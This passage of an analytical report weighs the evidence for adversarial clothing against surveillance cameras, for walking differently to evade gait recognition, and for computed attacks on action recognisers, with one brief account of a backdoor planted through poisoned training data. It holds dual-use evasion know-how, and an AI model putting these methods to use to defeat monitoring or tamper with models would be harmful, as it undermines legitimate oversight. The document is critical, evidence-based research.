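Several companies sell patterned clothes as protection from surveillance cameras, and some make broad claims for them. On its shop page, *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts*, Adversarial Apparel calls its shirts "untraceable" and claims they disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection. None of the clothing experiments described above tested a single shirt against all three. Most evidence for retail garments comes from designers' simulations or short demonstrations, and it usually supports a narrower claim than a buyer might assume.

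### What "works against cameras" can mean

A buyer might expect a garment to stop the camera from recording anything, software from detecting a person in the image, software from recognising her face even if it detects her, or people from noticing her. A garment can do one of these without doing the others.

A printed pattern does not stop a camera from recording; to do that, a garment has to interfere with the sensor. Urban Privacy, a German label, sells a coat with infrared lights in the hood meant to disrupt night-vision cameras, according to Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026). Such lights would probably do little by day, when most cameras filter out infrared. If the camera records the wearer, someone can later run better software on the footage, as Petrelli and colleagues did with their disguise videos.

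Clothing that hides a body from a person detector may not hide the face, because many face recognition systems look for faces without first finding a body. The Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, an interview with the designer Bill Swearingen, treats person detection and face recognition as different problems.

### Thirty-one million tests

Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, runs noRecognition, the most widely reported clothing project of 2026. He told reporters he had spent a year training a computer model to generate patterns that hide people and vehicles from detection software. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 towards a $5,000 goal by 4 September, the day before his crowdfunding campaign closed. The pledges, which average about $170 each, show strong demand but are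 not evidence that the clothes work.

TechSpot reports that Swearingen has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that can defeat all 11 detection algorithms he tried. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) gives the number as 31.7 million and says the tests were digital. Each test is a step in a computer search, so the total measures how long the search ran rather than how often a garment worked.

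A long search can also produce patterns that seem to work by chance. Suppose a detector misses one person in ten at random, and a computer tries 3.1 million patterns that have no effect, each on ten photographs. About 28 of the patterns would seem to hide the wearer in at least seven of their ten photographs. The remedy is to retest the best-scoring patterns on people who were not used in the search. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a summary of the project's research, reports that Swearingen does this and also compares each pattern with a plain black garment of the same size, a control that many academic clothing studies lack.

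According to hamradio.my's list, only five of the 11 models detect people, while four detect faces and two recognise them. "Defeating" all 11 could therefore mean hiding a body from some, hiding a face from others and causing the rest to misidentify the wearer. A pattern that works against a face model may be useless on a T-shirt, which does not cover the face.

Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others. He considers beating a single model "a solved problem" but is still searching for one pattern that works on many. Buyers need such a pattern because they usually do not know which model a camera runs.

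In simulations summarised by hamradio.my, full-coverage garments hid the wearer from a detector taken from a commercial surveillance camera in 148 of 240 trials (61.7 per cent), and from a version of YOLOv5 in 90 per cent. The first figure is useful because designers usually have to guess how well a pattern will transfer from research models to commercial ones. But it is a raw miss rate, and hamradio.my does not give the rate for the black garment in the same trials, so it is unclear how much the pattern contributed.

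Some press coverage claimed more than these results show. TechSpot says that the 11 algorithms include software used in systems "associated with" Flock's number-plate readers, Axon's body cameras and the face recognition company Clearview AI. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) concludes that the patterns can fool those products. This does not follow from the results, because a company may retrain an open model, choose a different threshold or combine the model with other software.

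### From the simulation to the shirt

According to the same summary, folds, distance and thermal cameras can make real fabric less effective than digital results suggest. Two Six Technologies, a research company, describes a researcher's two failed attempts to wear simulated designs, one made of cardboard squares. The simulation had not captured how materials bend and cast shadows on a body.

TechSpot, Fast Company Middle East and hamradio.my give no success rate for a printed noRecognition garment worn by a real person. If the garment lost the same proportion of its effect between simulation and camera tests as Zhu and colleagues' heat-altering clothes did, its 61.7 per cent would fall to about 44 per cent. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because the fabrics, detectors and simulations differ.

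Such a rate is harder to obtain for Swearingen's clothes because each garment, Fast Company Middle East reports, will carry a pattern generated for one person. A good result for one shirt would therefore not establish that the next one works. A unique pattern could also make its wearer easier to follow if a camera does detect her, because software or an officer could search other footage for the same shirt.

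Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. The secrecy may not protect the patterns for long, because cameras will photograph the shirts once people wear them outdoors. A company might also make the patterns less effective without ever obtaining one. In simulation, Li and colleagues made a detector much more resistant to adversarial clothing without showing it any during training.

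### One drive past a camera

In a public demonstration at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas on 7 August 2026, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns past a Flock camera. Flock's cameras read number plates, and the company says they can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage, decals and other visible details. The camera recorded the Toyota but reportedly did not classify it as a car. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, as quoted by TechSpot.

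Cluley (2026) likewise wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that Swearingen had shown that patterns can stop the cameras from detecting vehicles. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was* (2026) was more cautious, noting that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video.

A short calculation shows how little one pass can establish. If a wrap works on every one of $n$ independent passes, the lowest success rate that would produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time is

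$$p_{\min}=0.05^{1/n}$$

For one pass, $p_{\min}$ is 5 per cent, so even a wrap that usually fails could have passed the test. Ten passes out of ten would raise $p_{\min}$ to 74 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent would take 59 out of 59.

More passes would not show that the wrap caused the failure unless an unwrapped Yaris was tested too. TechSpot and Carscoops do not mention such a test, so the camera might have failed to classify the car anyway. Jalopnik reports that the town of Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29 per cent of the time. Reading a plate is a different task from recognising a car, but the figure suggests that these systems can make many mistakes without any adversarial pattern.

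The result is possible. Morgulis and colleagues repeatedly misled a production car's sign reader without access to its model. But when Di and colleagues wrapped a Peugeot in an adversarial pattern, all six detectors still found it in most photographs. Di and colleagues had adapted their pattern from a different car, so Swearingen's may have suited its target better.

The Toyota test also left open whether the system could identify the car. TechSpot and Carscoops do not say whether the camera read its number plate, and neither quotes a response from Flock.

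### Weckert's shirt and Cap_able's knitwear

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a flowery green and pink shirt in response to police cameras in the city that analyse behaviour. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera while its software drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him on a large screen. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he moved it away, and disappeared again when he raised it.

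The repetition makes coincidence an unlikely explanation, which the Toyota demonstration did not do. But Koebler held the shirt rather than wearing it, and he does not describe trying an ordinary shirt in the same position. An ordinary shirt might also have hidden him by covering part of his body. Weckert also provided the equipment, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how the shirt would perform against a police camera with a different model, threshold and viewing angle. Edwards (2026), in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, says that the shirt works on "certain" systems and is "no invisibility cloak".

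Didero and Conti (2022) trace the Italian company Cap_able's project to New York in 2019, followed by experiments with computerised knitting machines in Milan and a patent application in 2021. Knitting makes the pattern part of the fabric instead of printing it on the surface. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that the company later developed a cheaper printed T-shirt, whose first 100 pieces went on presale in July 2025.

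The company tests its clothes with YOLO and says that the T-shirt achieves "up to 75 percent orange confidence", meaning that the software labels part of the image as an orange. This does not show that the wearer is hidden, because a detector can draw an "orange" box on the shirt and a "person" box around the body in the same frame, and an alert for people would still go off. "Up to" also suggests that 75 percent was the best result. A buyer would learn more from the share of frames in which the detector drew no "person" box around the wearer, compared with the share for an ordinary T-shirt.

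According to Cone Magazine, the garments protect a wearer from all directions when the whole body is in view, but cameras can still recognise the wearer when only the face is in the frame. Didero and Conti began the work because of face recognition, but the tests Cone Magazine describes measure object detection.

### The Mozilla Foundation's hands-on review

Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* describes a test closer to an ordinary buyer's experience. A journalist in Paris set up a consumer security camera made by Imou to send a phone alert when it detected a human. She walked in front of it first without protection and then in each product. The camera sent no alert when she wore any of the four items from the seller Yelo Pomelo or any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing.

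Reflectacles, glasses that block, absorb or reflect infrared light, did not prevent the alert, which shows that the camera could still detect her during the product tests. The glasses did stop her iPhone from recognising her and a colleague's Windows computer from logging him in. The clothes and the glasses therefore succeeded at different tasks, and success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

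The garments failed against a second kind of software, a program trained to recognise body poses, which the reviewer used with a webcam. Such programs typically estimate the positions of points such as the shoulders, elbows and knees, and infer the pose from them. There is no particular reason to expect a pattern that lowers a detector's score for "person" to disrupt those estimates, and clothes usually leave the head and hands visible. However, some pose programs run a person detector first, and a shirt that fooled the detector could stop them from working.

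The webcam and the Imou camera may also have filmed her from different distances, so the type of software may not fully explain the difference in results. The review omits how many times she walked past in each garment and how far away she was, and it includes no loud shirt with an ordinary print for comparison. The review is fair evidence that some retail clothes can suppress one consumer camera's alerts, but weak evidence about street cameras, which usually film from farther away and from above.

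Prices range from $8 for an AntiAI Clothing mask to $770 for Cap_able's most expensive garment. The review covers Cap_able but gives no separate result for its clothes, so a buyer cannot tell whether the higher price brings better protection.

The table compares what these tests measured. None of them tested whether people noticed the wearer or the car.

| Test | Did the camera still record? | Did the software find the person or car? | Did it recognise the face? |
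|---|---|---|---|
| noRecognition, simulation | No camera used | Missed the person in 62% of trials on one detector and 90% on another | No rate given |
| noRecognition, Toyota | Yes | Reportedly not, on one pass | Does not apply |
| Weckert's shirt | Yes | Not while the reporter held it up | Not tested |
| Cap_able, YOLO tests | Not the question tested | Reported an "orange"; rate of missed people not given | Not tested |
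| Mozilla, patterned clothes | Not the question tested | No alert from one camera; pose software still worked | Not tested |
| Mozilla, infrared glasses | Not the question tested | Yes | No, on a phone and a computer |

### Protection or protest

The designers argue that people should be able to refuse automated tracking in public. Rachele Didero, Cap_able's founder, compares this refusal to declining cookies on a website, and told Cone Magazine that she wanted physical protection that is also legal. Swearingen describes his patterns as a way to "opt out of being tracked" and told reporters that he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might track participants.

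Didero also imagines people wearing her T-shirt to demonstrations, and cites reports that Hungary used face recognition against participants in Budapest Pride. Misunderstanding what the shirt does could be most harmful at demonstrations. Protesters' greatest risk is software that identifies their faces, possibly long after the event, and a shirt that hides a body from YOLO may do nothing to prevent that.

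Daniel Preuß of Urban Privacy says that face recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once", although he accepts that no garment can guarantee immunity. The evidence for decoy faces is poor, because detectors in the earlier T-shirt experiments nearly always found the wearer's own face as well. Swearingen tried shirts printed with dozens of faces and abandoned them, according to rawveg's account of a Dark Reading report.

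The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that the clothing is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. Schneier (2026) writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, "Without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology." He adds that even a tested garment could stop working after a software update. The buyer would have no way of knowing, because people on camera can't tell whether the system has recognised them.

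Some supporters value the clothes even if they don't work reliably. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, told the Guardian that they make "a powerful, public statement" and encourage debate (Hill, 2026, *'Adversarial clothing'*). Didero similarly told Cone Magazine that a garment may not always protect its wearer's identity but will still communicate its message. This is a reasonable case for wearing one, provided the wearer does not rely on it to stay anonymous, because a pattern loud enough to make a public statement is likely to attract police officers' attention too.

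### Face coverings and number plates

Laws on face coverings don't apply to a patterned shirt, because it leaves the face bare. They could apply to a neck gaiter, which noRecognition also sells, if the wearer pulls it up over the face. France's Law 2010-1192 forbids people in public places to wear clothing intended to conceal the face, with exceptions for purposes such as health, work and sport. In England and Wales, section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 lets police order people to remove items worn mainly to conceal their identity, in areas where a senior officer has authorised the power.

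Covering the face can also lead to a confrontation with police even where no general ban applies. Cone Magazine describes a man who covered his face as he walked past live face recognition cameras in London in January 2019. Officers surrounded him and fined him for disturbing public order.

The rules on number plates are stricter. In Britain, the Road Vehicles (Display of Registration Marks) Regulations 2001 forbid treating a plate in a way that makes it harder to read by eye or prevents a camera from taking a true picture of it. California's Vehicle Code bans the sale and use of products that obscure a plate from either electronic readers or people. A treated plate can therefore be illegal even if people can still read it. Gizmodo calls plate sprays and covers "almost always illegal". A wrap that leaves the plate clear does not break these particular rules, but cameras can still read the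 plate.

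## Changing one's walk to mislead gait recognition

Gait recognition can work at distances where a camera cannot capture a usable face, and wearing a patterned shirt or covering the face does not change how a person walks. Someone who wants to avoid it might limp, stoop or take longer steps. In 2018 Watrix, a Beijing company whose software Chinese police were testing, claimed that limping or hunching would not prevent recognition. Researchers have rarely tested deliberate changes of walk on camera systems, so most of the evidence is indirect. It suggests that a changed walk can prevent some matches but leaves a lot of identifying information, because these systems also measure body shape.

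### From video to signature

Most systems first separate the walker from the background in every frame, which gives a series of silhouettes. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scales each silhouette to 64 pixels square, and also uses the positions of 17 joints and other body points and a 3D body model with 6,890 surface points. A neural network turns the sequence into a signature, the equivalent of a face template, and the system looks for the stored walk with the most similar signature.

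Older systems often averaged the silhouettes into a single picture, which Isaac (2018), in *Robust Analytics for Video-Based Gait Biometrics*, calls a gait energy image:

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}B_t(x,y)$$

$B_t(x,y)$ is 1 if the body covers pixel $(x,y)$ in frame $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of frames. A pixel in the middle of the chest has a value of 1 in the average because the body always covers it. A pixel that the shin crosses in 30 frames out of 100 has a value of 0.3. The picture therefore shows both the body's build and the limbs' swing. Newer networks usually process the frames without averaging them first, but they use the same outlines, which, according to *Two-Point Gait* (2013), "inherently entangle body shape and gait".

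*Silhouette-Based Gait Analysis/Recognition* lists height, width and bodily proportions as shape cues, and stride and arm swing as movement cues. A person can shorten their stride at will but cannot change the length of their thighs, although a long coat may hide them. Stooping changes the body's outline without changing the skeleton, so posture falls between the two kinds of cue. Scaling every silhouette to the same size removes most information about height but keeps the body's proportions.

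### Recognising people who stand still

For *Cross-Covariate Gait Recognition*, Zou, Fan and colleagues (2023) filmed 970 people from 33 viewpoints in 53 conditions, one of which was standing still. They trained recognisers on some of the people and tested them on about 400 others, comparing each recording with stored normal walks. Random guessing would be right about once in 400 tries. When people stood still, a silhouette recogniser called DeepGaitV2 identified 45 per cent of recordings correctly, and ParsingGait, which also labels the parts of the body, identified 61 per cent. Nobody was walking in these recordings, so the matches must have come from body shape, posture and perhaps the outline of clothes and hair.

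Software can identify people from both their poses and their movement as they walk. Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, analysed the strides of 57 people who walked with reflective markers on their bodies. When the researchers reduced each stride to a single average pose, their software still matched 91 per cent of strides to the right person, and when they used only the first pose, it matched 94 per cent. Removing the static poses and keeping only the changes between them did not reduce accuracy. Someone who changes one feature of her walk may therefore leave enough others to identify her.

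That test used precise laboratory measurements of people walking normally, so it probably overstates what a street camera could do. Also, because every recording began at the same point in the stride, the first pose can show how far apart the feet were as well as body shape.

Camera studies give some support to the finding about movement. In *Exploratory Factor Analysis of Gait Recognition*, Bouchrika and Nixon (2008) used movement features to identify 73.4 per cent of 440 samples under varied conditions. In *Privacy Beyond the Face*, recognisers that used joint positions were over 80 per cent accurate after software had replaced people's whole appearance in the video. However, joint positions still reveal relative limb lengths, so this result does not isolate movement.

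### Testing the Watrix claim

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese police test gait-recognition technology from AI start-up Watrix* repeats the claim that disguises and fake limping will not fool the system, but adds that covering the legs would reduce the recognition score. Huang, a co-founder of Watrix, puts the system's accuracy at more than 96 per cent "at the laboratory level". That figure does not measure how often the system recognises someone who limps.

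Zou and colleagues recorded several changes that a person could make on purpose, although nobody in the study was trying to avoid recognition. The table gives the percentage of recordings that each recogniser identified correctly.

| Condition | DeepGaitV2 | ParsingGait |
|---|---|---|
| Second normal walk | 82.3 | 90.7 |
| Carrying a bag | 75.4 | 86.1 |
| Hands in pockets | 74.8 | 83.9 |
| Walking fast, close to a trot | 60.7 | 74.1 |
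| Carrying an umbrella | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Thick coat | 53.5 | 66.8 |
| Thick coat, umbrella, bag and fast walk | 27.6 | 35.7 |

Walking fast reduced accuracy by 22 percentage points for one recogniser and 17 for the other, so changing one's walk can sometimes mislead gait recognition. But both recognisers still identified most of the fast walkers, which makes it plausible that a single change of this kind often fails.

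A limp might work better than these figures suggest. Both recognisers had trained on other people walking in all 53 conditions, so they had learned which features stay stable when someone walks faster. They would not have trained on an invented limp. However, Watrix could have trained its system on people who limp, and that system may differ from both of these.

Stooping changes the body's outline. In *Gait Recognition by Deformable Registration* (2018), Makihara, Adachi and colleagues note that people are harder to recognise when they look down at a phone or carry something heavy. Their method compensates for the change in posture by stretching and bending the images before comparing them. Stooping can therefore interfere with recognition, but designers can correct for at least part of the effect.

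Other researchers have filmed 40 people who used clothing and posture to disguise themselves to varying degrees, and the recognisers they tried averaged below 40 per cent accuracy. This is closer to a direct test, but the average also covers thick coats, different shoes and white gowns, so it does not show the effect of posture alone. No published test appears to measure how often a current commercial system recognises people who limp or hunch on purpose, so the available evidence does not establish whether limping would work.

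### Coats and shoes

In the table, a thick coat reduced accuracy more than walking fast did. A coat hides the waist and thighs, and a heavy one may also change how its wearer moves. Clothing had a similar effect in another dataset, SUSTech1K, where Lin and colleagues report that DeepGaitV2 identified 83.5 per cent of normal walks but only 46.3 per cent when clothing changed.

One joint-based recogniser's score fell from 55.0 to 24.7 per cent in the same comparison, although joint positions should in principle depend less on clothing than silhouettes do. The score probably fell because the software has to estimate where the knees and hips are under loose cloth.

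Shoes can change how a person walks. *Trait of Gait* (2019) notes that people in high heels need more control over their balance and tend to keep both feet on the ground for longer in each stride. *On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness* (2026), which studied recognition from footsteps rather than camera images, found that the effect of changing shoes varied from person to person. But part of the effect was shared, and software could learn that part from one group and apply it to new people. More varied training data improved recognition but did not solve the problem. A change of shoes may therefore work for one person and not another, and may become less effective as developers collect more examples.

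### From indoor collections to the street

Gait recognition is much less accurate on ordinary footage than in the laboratory, even when nobody tries to evade it. Nguyen and colleagues cite accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent for leading recognisers, including GaitPart, on two laboratory datasets. In later tests, GaitPart's accuracy was only 44.0 per cent on GREW and 28.2 per cent on Gait3D, two datasets filmed in everyday settings.

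*Gait Recognition in the Wild* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) introduced GREW, a dataset built from the natural footage of hundreds of cameras, because earlier datasets were recorded in controlled surroundings. GREW covers about 26,000 people, and the Gait3D dataset covers 4,000. Clothes, viewpoints and obstructions vary more in these two datasets than in the earlier ones, and the large number of people makes it harder to identify the right person.

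Newer recognisers have regained much of the lost accuracy. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the most similar stored walk belonged to the right person.

| Recogniser | GREW | Gait3D |
|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 46.3 | 36.7 |
| DeepGaitV2 (2023) | 77.7 | 74.4 |
| Silhouettes with a generative model (2025) | 81.2 | 78.3 |
| Geometric method (2026) | 81.0 | 76.7 |

The 2025 figures come from *Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) and the 2026 figures from *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026). Combining several kinds of information raises scores further. The highest scores Lin and colleagues list are 85.8 per cent on GREW, using silhouettes and joints, and 85.6 per cent on Gait3D, using silhouettes, joints and labelled body parts.

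These recognisers had been trained on other people from the same collection. Lin and colleagues' own system scored 81.6 per cent on Gait3D after training on it, but only 26.3 or 28.8 per cent after training on a different collection. Installing a recogniser without adapting it to the site may therefore reduce its accuracy more than a walker could by limping.

Poor silhouettes are another source of error. *RobustGait* (2025) points out that collections use different software to extract them, which can bias comparisons between recognisers. In the dark, silhouette methods identified at most 27.3 per cent of people in SUSTech1K, according to the 2025 generative-model study. If a recogniser fails to identify someone who limps past a camera at night, the cause may be the darkness rather than the limp.

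The scores also come from a simpler task than surveillance. The person being tested always has a walk on file, and the recogniser only has to rank it first. A watchlist system must also decide whether she is on the list, and a changed walk could push her below its confidence threshold even if her stored walk remained the closest match.

### Impersonation on camera

The Watrix claim concerns dodging. Studies of imitation test impersonation instead, so they say little about it.

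Hadid, Ghahramani and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Gait Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, tested impersonation on camera with 22 people, none of whom tried to copy another person's walk. The volunteers walked through a laboratory tunnel in their own clothes and again in identical white overalls. The researchers measured how often the software confused one person with another.

The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users. It was 4 per cent in ordinary conditions and 28 per cent when everyone wore overalls. At a threshold that rejected 10 per cent of genuine users, the system accepted about 60 per cent of impostors in matching clothes. It accepted about 80 per cent when it compared each person with the volunteer most similar in build.

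The results show that impersonation can succeed without acting. With only 22 volunteers, the most similar pair may not have been very alike, so an impostor with more people to choose from could do better. But the baseline figure came from a separate group of 113 people, so differences between the groups may explain part of the increase.

Hadid and colleagues then changed the recogniser to analyse the body in ten horizontal strips, so that altered parts of the body would not distort measurements of the rest. This reduced the two acceptance rates to about 15 and 20 per cent, but caused slightly more errors in ordinary use. Both versions predate the neural networks in the tables above, so the rates do not apply to current systems.

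### Imitation with body-worn sensors

People have imitated someone else's walk in tests of body-worn motion sensors, such as those that let a phone check who is carrying it. These sensors record acceleration and rotation, not the body's outline, so the results cannot be applied to cameras.

*Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks* summarises an early experiment in which 13 students each made 15 attempts to match a target's walk in a 30-minute session. They could not watch the target and saw only a live display of their own acceleration. Some passed the system's threshold, but the test was probably too easy because the target supplied only five recordings and the sensor took few measurements per second.

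Davrondzhon Gafurov and colleagues found that minimal-effort imitation did not significantly improve an impostor's chances. But *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition* reports that attackers can be a serious threat if they know which user's walk is most like their own. Choosing a suitable target mattered with both sensors and cameras. Isaac also describes a 2010 study of 50 people that found a "plateau" in how well one person can mimic another.

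More training does not always help people imitate another person's walk. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* (2023) describes an experiment by Muhammad Muaaz and colleagues, who collected walks from 35 people. Imitators watched and rehearsed a target's walk for 10 minutes, then received live feedback while they walked. The system discarded 27 per cent of their attempts as abnormal, and the researchers concluded that trying harder made the imitators' strides more irregular.

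A treadmill gave better results because it let the trainer control the imitator's speed and guide other features of the walk. With 18 users and one imitator, the average false accept rate, the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, rose from 4 to 26 per cent. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (2020) reports 43.66 per cent, apparently from the same line of work but perhaps with a different recogniser. Both figures depend heavily on one imitator's abilities.

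The 2023 dictionary study built a collection of recorded walks and used the one closest to the target's, so no one had to be trained for each target. This raised average false accept rates from 6–14 per cent to 32–40 per cent.

### Computed changes to silhouettes

Computed attacks on camera-based gait recognition can be far more effective, but those with reported results are digital. *Computer Vision-Based Gait Recognition on the Edge* describes a privacy method that cuts recognition accuracy from 100 to 1.57 per cent by deforming a person's silhouettes in a recorded video. Other researchers add faint noise to gait images or generate a false video of someone walking. *GaitProtector* (2026) alters a recorded walk so that it resembles another person's.

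No walker performed any of these changes on camera. The software can adjust the outline separately in every frame, including parts that a person cannot move independently. To turn such a result into a physical method, researchers would have to limit the search to movements that people can make and repeat, then film people making them.

### When a new walk becomes familiar

Suppose a woman adopts the same limp whenever she passes a certain camera. The system stores signatures $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ and measures how far her new signature $q$ is from the nearest one:

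$$d(q)=\min_i\lVert q-s_i\rVert$$

Suppose a gait recognition system reports a match when the distance between two recorded walks is less than, say, 1.0. A woman limps to mislead it, and her limping walk is 1.6 from her ordinary walk, so the system does not recognise her. If it stores that walk, and her limp the next day is only 0.4 from it, the system links the two visits without knowing her name. It can attach her name to both if face recognition or an entry card identifies her on either day. Nguyen and colleagues note that surveillance systems can use face and gait together.

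A consistent limp therefore protects her only until the system has stored it under her name. To keep evading recognition, she would have to walk differently each time, though her proportions would stay the same. The irregular strides that spoiled the sensor imitators' attempts might help her, but a very unusual walk could also attract a guard's attention or trigger software that detects abnormal behaviour.

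## Computed movements and flickering light against action recognition

Unlike gait recognition, which identifies a person by her walk, action recognition classifies what she is doing. Researchers have made it fail with altered recordings, a flickering lamp and a printed pattern. Most of the high success rates come from experiments that altered data files. Few of the experiments put anything in front of a camera, and in none of them did a person use movement alone to mislead a recogniser that had not been tampered with.

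### From frames or joints to a label

A video recogniser takes a fixed number of frames and assigns a probability to each activity on its list. I3D, a 2017 network that many later designs build on, can take 90 frames of 224 by 224 pixels and choose among 400 activities, such as ironing and juggling. Its filters compare pixels across neighbouring frames as well as within each frame, so the network can respond to movement.

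Other recognisers receive only the positions of a person's joints over time, which a pose estimator finds in each frame. Many of them treat the body as a graph, with joints as points and bones as the links between them. A skeleton of 25 joints in three dimensions takes 75 numbers per frame, while an I3D frame takes about 150,000. Clothing and lighting can affect the recogniser only through errors in the pose estimates. Having fewer values also makes it harder for an attacker to hide changes, because moving a single joint can look obviously wrong.

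### Small changes to recorded joints

Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, searched for changes to recorded joint positions that alter the label but are hard to notice. Their method, SMART, minimises

$$L=0.4\,L_{\text{label}}+0.6\,\big(0.3\,L_{\text{move}}+0.7\,L_{\text{bone}}\big),\qquad L_{\text{move}}=0.6\,\lVert q-\hat q\rVert^2+0.4\,\lVert \ddot q-\ddot{\hat q}\rVert^2$$

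Here $q$ is the original sequence of joint positions, $\hat q$ is the altered one, and two dots mark acceleration. $L_{\text{label}}$ falls as the recogniser's output moves away from the correct label, and $L_{\text{bone}}$ penalises any change in bone length in any frame.

The acceleration term matters because small displacements can produce severe jitter. Suppose the change moves a motionless hand 1 centimetre up and 1 centimetre down in alternate frames, at 30 frames a second. The hand stays within a centimetre of its true position, but its acceleration reaches about 36 metres per second squared, nearly four times gravity.

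With full access to the recogniser, SMART changed the label of 97 to 99 per cent of recordings in each of three datasets, averaged over five recognisers. In one case the recogniser confused standing up from a chair with putting on a shoe. When the attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random in advance, its average success rate was 72 to 90 per cent. All these results come from digital tests.

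Changes transferred erratically between recognisers, as with the altered road signs. Those computed on one recogniser misled three others about 98 per cent of the time but a fourth, MSG3D, only 3 per cent. In a later test on the same dataset, changes computed on a different recogniser misled MSG3D 99 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues also recruited 41 people to watch the altered skeletons move. The volunteers chose the original label over the recogniser's new one 93 per cent of the time. When they watched the original and altered versions side by side, they saw no difference in 82 per cent of pairs. In a separate comparison, however, viewers missed the change in 90 per cent of motions altered to mislead one recogniser but only 42 per cent of those altered to mislead another.

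*BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs only the recogniser's final label. The search starts with a recording of a different activity and moves it step by step towards the recording to be disguised, keeping only steps that leave the label wrong. It then adjusts the result towards the nearest motion with correct bone lengths and possible joint angles.

BASAR succeeded in every trial, but this is almost inevitable because its search starts with a wrong label and keeps it throughout. A more useful measure is the share of final motions that kept to the limits on bones and joints in every frame. The table shows this share as a percentage, with and without the final adjustment. HDM05 is a clean motion-capture dataset, while NTU60 comes from a depth camera and is much noisier.

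| Recogniser | HDM05, adjusted | HDM05, unadjusted | NTU60, adjusted | NTU60, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.6 | 0 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| MSG3D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| SGN | 60.5 | 0 | 29.0 | 4.6 |

On clean data, nearly all the motions that misled ST-GCN were anatomically possible, but almost none of those that misled MSG3D were. Recording errors may explain some of the low figures on NTU60.

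### Whether a person could perform the change

*Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes poses within these limits as "realizable by humans". That is reasonable for a single pose but less so for a whole movement, because the limits do not cover balance, strength or contact with the floor. BASAR also looks for a motion just across the boundary between two labels, so a small error by the performer or the pose estimator could bring back the correct label.

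In one respect the studies set a harder standard than a real evader would face, because a guard has no original movement to compare with the altered one. The change can therefore be larger, which should also make it easier to perform. BASAR had to make larger changes to mislead SGN, and the anatomically possible results looked natural on their own, though different from the originals. But volunteers chose the original label for only 67 per cent of the motions altered to mislead SGN. In some of the other cases the action itself may have changed, so the recogniser's new label may have been reasonable.

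An attack on recorded skeleton data can succeed even if nobody could physically perform it. *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition* (Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021) describes misleading recognisers by altering only the lengths of the bones, about 30 values, without changing how the person moved. Training on the altered skeletons made the recogniser more resistant and also more accurate on ordinary recordings.

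A newer method produces smoother movements. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a generative model trained on natural motion to make the changes. They tested it on four recent recognisers defended by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input to make small designed changes less effective. On 100STYLE, a dataset of 100 styles of movement, their method always succeeded, while SMART succeeded 34 per cent of the time. Unexpectedly, SMART did better, at 42 per cent, when they computed its changes on other recognisers. SMART's figures may therefore be a poor guide to what it could achieve.

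Chang and colleagues argue that people could physically perform their altered motions, which had little foot sliding and nearly constant bone lengths, but they report only digital results and no test with performers. Their method steers a motion towards what the generator has learned about another class, so some of its successes may be motions whose style really changed.

*Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) tested movements that people performed in front of a Kinect depth camera. A rare trigger action made the recogniser report a label the attacker had chosen. However, the researchers had first put altered examples into the recogniser's training data, so the method would not help a passer-by facing a system that nobody had tampered with.

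An attacker in front of a camera must also make a change that survives pose estimation. In another digital test, *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, Mroczek and Kepski (2026) altered the pixels of sports videos before pose estimation and measured the action recogniser's accuracy. The table shows this accuracy as a percentage for four pose estimators.

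| Pose estimator | Original video | Random noise | Computed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 72.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 73.5 | 72.4 | 66.3 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 76.8 | 72.5 | 69.9 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 71.7 | 65.3 | 57.9 |

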